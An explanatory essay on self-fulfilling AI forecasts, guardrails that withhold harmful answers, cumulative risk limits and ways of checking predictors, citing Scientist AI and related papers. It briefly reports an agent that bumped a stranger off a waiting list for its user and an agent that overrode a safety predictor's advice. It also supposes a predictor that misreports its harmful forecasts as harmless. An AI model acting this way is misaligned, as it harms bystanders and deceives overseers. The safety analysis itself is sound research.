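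Customers may also prefer a product that acts on its forecasts. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people usually want a result, not advice about how to get it. An investor, for example, wants profits rather than stock tips. Human review also slows decisions. If it takes up half of a trading system's decision time, making the software infinitely fast would only double the system's speed, so the operator has a strong incentive to remove the human reviewer.

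Gwern's essay gives YouTube as an example of a predictor losing out in this way. YouTube moved from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a trial-and-error algorithm. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow such changes. They aren't inevitable, but a company that sells only forecasts may have to compete with others whose products also take actions.

### Do buyers reward accuracy?

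The market may favour accurate predictors, since people buy forecasts to learn what will happen. This is plausible when buyers bear the consequences of mistakes and can check many forecasts quickly. For example, an insurer that underestimates the risk of accidents loses money, and it has thousands of claims to learn from.

Checking a company's forecasts takes more data than people might expect. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and one company forecasts 80% while another always forecasts 90%. The honest company's squared error is only 0.01 lower per question on average, while the standard deviation of the difference is 0.08. It takes about 256 questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a measure of how much that average could vary by chance. A large lender could collect that many results quickly, but a founder asking about one startup can't.

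Buyers who haven't seen enough of a predictor's results have to judge it in other ways. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", so even people looking for an impartial adviser may pick one that agrees with them. Other buyers may judge a forecasting system by its own estimate of its benefits. In Bastani and colleagues' simulation, the estimated gain was about 60% and the real gain was zero. A city that compared several such systems by their own estimates would tend to buy the one that overestimated most.

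Some buyers don't want accuracy. A manager who has already decided on a project might ask ten companies for forecasts and show the board only the most optimistic one. An investor who profits when a share price falls might pay for a prediction of a fall from a forecaster whom other investors will believe, whether or not the price would have fallen anyway.

When forecasts affect outcomes, even buyers who care only about accuracy can reward influence. Suppose one newspaper prints a 5% chance of a run on each bank in its region, and a newspaper in another region prints a 99% chance for each of its banks. The second newspaper's forecasts cause runs, so its error is lower, as in the developer's regional trial. Readers who compare the two track records will subscribe to the second newspaper.

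Having both newspapers cover the same bank doesn't solve the problem. If one prints 5% and the other 99%, depositors see the higher figure and panic. The first newspaper's expected error is then about 0.89, even though its forecast would have been accurate if the other had printed nothing. It could match its rival's score by taking the rival's forecast into account, but that would mean printing 99% too.

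Rewarding accuracy is much safer when a forecast can't change the outcome. For example, farmers can choose the most accurate rain forecast without affecting how much it rains.

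## Safeguards that would have to be added

Better training wouldn't stop a speculator from searching for a harmful rumour, or a hospital from using an accurate forecast to withhold treatment. Safeguards against these harms have to apply to the answers people see and how they use them.

### Withholding harmful answers

Scientist AI puts a guardrail between the predictor and its users, to catch answers that would do harm even though they are accurate. The operators first name a harmful event H, such as a run on a particular bank. Before releasing an answer, the software asks the predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if nothing does. Bengio and colleagues compare the two in log-odds:

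increase = log-odds(H if the system releases the answer) − log-odds(H if it releases nothing)

The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. An answer that lowers the risk counts as an increase of zero.

Suppose the chance of a run is 5% if the newspaper prints nothing, a log-odds of −2.94 using natural logarithms. Printing a forecast of 99% raises the chance to 99%, a log-odds of 4.60, so the increase is 7.54. With α at 0.1, the guardrail withholds this forecast and releases the 5% forecast, which doesn't change the risk. Log-odds also make the rule strict about rare disasters. Doubling a 1-in-10,000 risk counts as an increase of 0.69, the same as going from 50% to 67%.

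How well a guardrail works depends heavily on its threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) used 10,000 simulated episodes to test an earlier kind of guardrail, which blocked any action whose estimated chance of harm was above a threshold. The agent almost never died when the threshold was low enough, but at 10% it died often, even when the guardrail knew the true probabilities. Risks below the threshold can still add up, so an agent that takes 20 actions with a 9% risk of death each has about an 85% chance of dying.

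Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people because it is a judgment about values. They admit that defining H is very difficult, and that a definition that withstood optimization pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training objective. If H is ambiguously worded, a good predictor should also give some weight to the more dangerous readings.

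A guardrail can miss harms nobody thought to specify. *AI Safety* describes a user who asked an AI agent whether it could move them up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the list. A guardrail that checked only for deaths and cyberattacks would probably have allowed this.

The rule also helps only when withholding a forecast is safer than giving it. In a hospital, withholding a warning about a patient's blood pressure could be fatal, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Withholding a forecast can also reveal information. If a newspaper prints forecasts for every bank except one, depositors may guess why, and then leaving out the forecast doesn't protect anyone.

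*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit for models that can produce any text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a guard would make mistakes in practice. The limit also matters less for a predictor that returns only a percentage than for one that adds a written explanation.

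People and software may also treat a guardrail's verdict as approval. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent that was about to file a dispute to get a video restored. A safety predictor returned a risk score of zero but advised finding a safer next step. The agent took the score as confirmation that it had met all the conditions and went ahead with the original dispute. Scientist AI's guardrail blocks answers instead of giving advice, so an agent can't ignore it this way. But users may still assume that any answer it releases is safe to act on.

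### Many small risks

Answers that each pass the guardrail can still cause a disaster together. Suppose the chance of H is 1 in 10,000 if the system never answers, and each released answer adds 0.001 to the log-odds of H. That is a hundredth of the 0.1 threshold, so every answer passes. The table shows what happens if the effects add up.

| Releases | Total increase in log-odds | Chance of H |
|---|---|---|
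| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 69% |

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate condition on the whole run of releases:

log-odds(H with the guarded system) − log-odds(H with a system that never answers) ≤ A

Here A is the largest total increase the designers accept. Their safety argument depends on this condition even if the predictor matches the posterior exactly. The condition doesn't follow from the rule for single answers, so someone has to check or assume it for each harm and each way of using the system.

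A risk budget is one way to meet the condition. If the log-odds of H may rise by at most 1 over 10,000 releases, each release can add at most 0.0001. For a 1-in-10,000 risk, the guardrail would have to detect a change of one in 100 million in the probability of H, and an approximate predictor is unlikely to be that precise. The software could instead subtract each predicted increase from the budget and stop answering when the budget runs out, but a hospital might then lose its forecasts in the middle of an epidemic.

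Both methods also require knowing how the effects of separate answers combine, a problem Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. Ten similar warnings may do little more harm than one, but three individually harmless answers may together explain how to make a weapon.

A record of each user's earlier questions would help the guardrail estimate the risk of answering. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about a rumour is a speculator who would spread it, raising the chance of a bank run from 5% to 80%. If the guardrail has no information about who is asking, it should estimate that answering adds only 0.016 to the log-odds of a run, so it would allow the answer. If its input includes a record showing that the same person has already asked about 999 other rumours, its estimate should be far higher. The Scientist AI rule allows for such a record but doesn't require one. Keeping it would reduce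 users' privacy somewhat, and a speculator could evade it by using several accounts.

### Choosing between forecasts that would both come true

When several forecasts are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues require the software outside the predictor to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. One criterion is how close each forecast is to being self-consistent, but in the bank example the 5% and 99% forecasts are both exactly self-consistent. The predictor's record on past data doesn't help either, because both forecasts come from the same predictor. They differ in predicted harm, which is lower for the 5% forecast. Perdomo's result that accurate social predictions are always achievable but often undesirable is another reason to consider harm.

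A rule that picks the least harmful self-consistent forecast works well when nearly everyone agrees on what counts as harm. But suppose donors and volunteers abandon whichever candidate seems to be losing an election, so that forecasts of 40% and 60% for the same candidate would each prove accurate if published. People disagree about which result would be worse, so whoever writes the rule helps to decide the election. An audit would reveal the rule but couldn't make it neutral. Releasing no forecast would avoid the choice, but people would lose the information a forecast provides.

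*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that rewarding predictions for producing desirable outcomes would essentially build an agent. A rule that picks between two accurate forecasts is only a small step toward this, because it makes one yes-or-no choice and doesn't change the predictor. Picking from a million answers is equivalent to about 20 such choices and could steer events much more precisely.

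The predictor also has to model what each forecast would cause. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies how to learn this from existing data, so that developers can foresee harm before deployment. The paper warns that companies whose predictions strongly influence people could use the same knowledge to steer them for profit.

### Questions that the answer cannot affect

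Operators could avoid self-fulfilling forecasts altogether by limiting what users can ask. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers allowing questions only about the past. If the training data end in June and developers finish the model in December, users could ask about the months in between, and no answer could change what happened then. But users would get no forecasts of the future, and developers would have to leave those months out of the training data. Developers could instead train on everything and let users ask about a past that didn't happen, such as a nuclear war in 2020. However, the training data would show that there was no such war, so the model might treat the question as fiction.

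An answer can cause harm even when the question is limited to facts the answer can't change. If the question is whether a bank had enough cash last Friday, publishing "probably not" could start a run on Monday. An answer about chemistry can help someone make a poison.

Another proposal is to ask the model about a world in which nobody reads its answer. People would commit in advance to ignoring the model whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, then ask it what would happen in that case. This proposal applies the idea of the counterfactual oracle to the question instead of the scoring. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is generally pessimistic about it, partly because other AI systems might predict the ignored answer and people might act on those predictions. The paper rates asking about a world with no powerful AI as somewhat more promising.

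In either case, as with a counterfactual oracle, the answer may be wrong once people in the real world read it. If depositors panic at any published forecast, then publishing a forecast that is correct for a world without one would start a bank run. Even a harmless answer may be of little use. For example, drivers don't need a forecast of what traffic would be like if nobody used a navigation service.

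### Measuring what happens to people

In the radiotherapy example, accuracy as usually measured improved while more patients died, so a hospital has to measure survival directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose some doctors or hospitals to get access to a model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors or hospitals didn't get access. Randomizing doctors instead of patients helps because a doctor who has used the model for one patient may treat the next one differently too. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model is less reliable, since other policies may have changed at the same time.

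The evidence on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why randomization matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a non-randomized study of an early-warning system. Deaths in hospital were 18.7% lower, after adjustment, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or when a shift has enough nurses, and both affect survival, so the review rates the study at serious risk of bias. A before-and-after study of another system, also not randomized, found a similar reduction of 17% after adjusting for the mix of patients, the season and long-term trends.

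*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a stronger test, a stepped-wedge trial at several hospitals. Every group starts without the system and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Some of the authors work for VUNO, the company behind the system, so it is especially useful to have the plan published before the results.

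Such trials need many patients. If researchers randomized individuals, they would need about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Randomizing hospitals would take more patients, because those at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, each group would need about 27 hospitals. Even with individual randomization, detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 risk would take about 235,000 people in each group, so trials can't rule out rare disasters even though they can find common harms.

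Trials can also create selection pressure. Using one trial to decide whether a hospital should keep a model creates very little pressure. Testing hundreds of predictors and keeping the one with the best patient outcomes would create far more. It would also break Scientist AI's ban on choosing predictors by their effects.

### One predictor for several goals

Hospitals could also use a predictor designed for making decisions. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) proposes a model that estimates p(x, d), the chance of a good outcome for person x if someone makes decision d. Users supply a goal, expressed as a loss, and pick the decision with the lowest expected loss. The goal could be an accurate forecast, a good outcome, or some balance of the two. Kim and Perdomo call the model a performative omnipredictor if, for every goal in a chosen collection, this method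 does almost as well as the best decision rule in a chosen set.

Their main example has two kinds of people and two possible decisions, which could be two kinds of pupils and two kinds of extra help. Each kind of help is right for half of the pupils, who have a 70% chance of graduating with the right kind and a 30% chance with the wrong kind. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, would forecast 50% for everyone if it treated the kind of pupil and the kind of help as separate factors, because neither makes a difference on average. An omnipredictor has to capture how the two combine, so that a school can use it to choose the help that gets the most pupils to graduate.

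To train such a model, Kim and Perdomo's algorithm searches for a goal and a decision rule for which the model's estimate of the expected loss is off by more than a small amount ε. It corrects the model and searches again, and the number of corrections grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². Once no such errors remain, the decisions the model recommends have an expected loss within 2ε of the best rule's. This holds however complicated the real relationship between people, decisions and outcomes is.

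A model like this could have shown the medical centre how survival depended on radiotherapy, but the algorithm learns from randomly assigned decisions. Collecting that data would mean randomly withholding radiotherapy from half the patients, and some would die as a result. An existing trial can sometimes supply the data, but a newspaper couldn't responsibly print random forecasts of bank runs to collect it.

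The method also assumes that a decision about one person affects only that person's outcome, which isn't true of depositors or drivers. The same model can serve opposite goals. In the example, someone could use it just as well to learn how to keep pupils from graduating, so it would still need a guardrail.

### A system that responds to consequences

Adding a guardrail changes the argument for safety. The predictor still has no incentive to prevent a bank run, but the system as a whole now withholds a forecast because of what the forecast would cause. Bengio and colleagues accept this and call the guarded predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive". The system's safety then depends on three conditions that removing the predictor's incentive to control outcomes doesn't guarantee: people have specified the right harm, withholding a forecast is safe, and the harm estimates are accurate enough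 to keep the total risk within its limit.

Supporters argue that the safeguards' sensitivity to consequences is explicit and sits outside the predictor. People can read the rule, test it on past cases and change the threshold, which they can't do with an aim hidden in a network's weights. *AI Safety* describes a wider version, in which people define the unacceptable harms and decide which actions need human approval. For example, if an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the problem, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Depending on the estimates, the surrounding software can allow the patch, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

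This is a good defence of the rule, but an auditor can't check the predictor's estimates just by reading the rule. The instruction "withhold if the increase is 0.1 or more" is easy to understand, but a neural network estimates the increase.

The missing incentive still matters because the guardrail relies on the predictor to assess the effects of its own answers. If training had rewarded the predictor for making depositors more predictable, it could gain by forecasting a 99% chance of a bank run and by reporting that the forecast was harmless. The guardrail would then fail when people needed it. A predictor that developers rewarded for low recorded harm might also gain by discouraging people from reporting harm. A predictor trained without such rewards gains nothing from the guardrail releasing or blocking an answer, so it is a more trustworthy checker.

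A predictor that checks its own forecasts can be wrong even if it has no stake in the outcome. If it mistakenly believes that depositors ignore newspapers, it may give a dangerous forecast and also rate it as harmless. *AI Safety* therefore recommends adding checks that are at least partly independent of the predictor, such as separate verifiers, ordinary software controls, and monitoring through a one-way channel that the agent can't alter.
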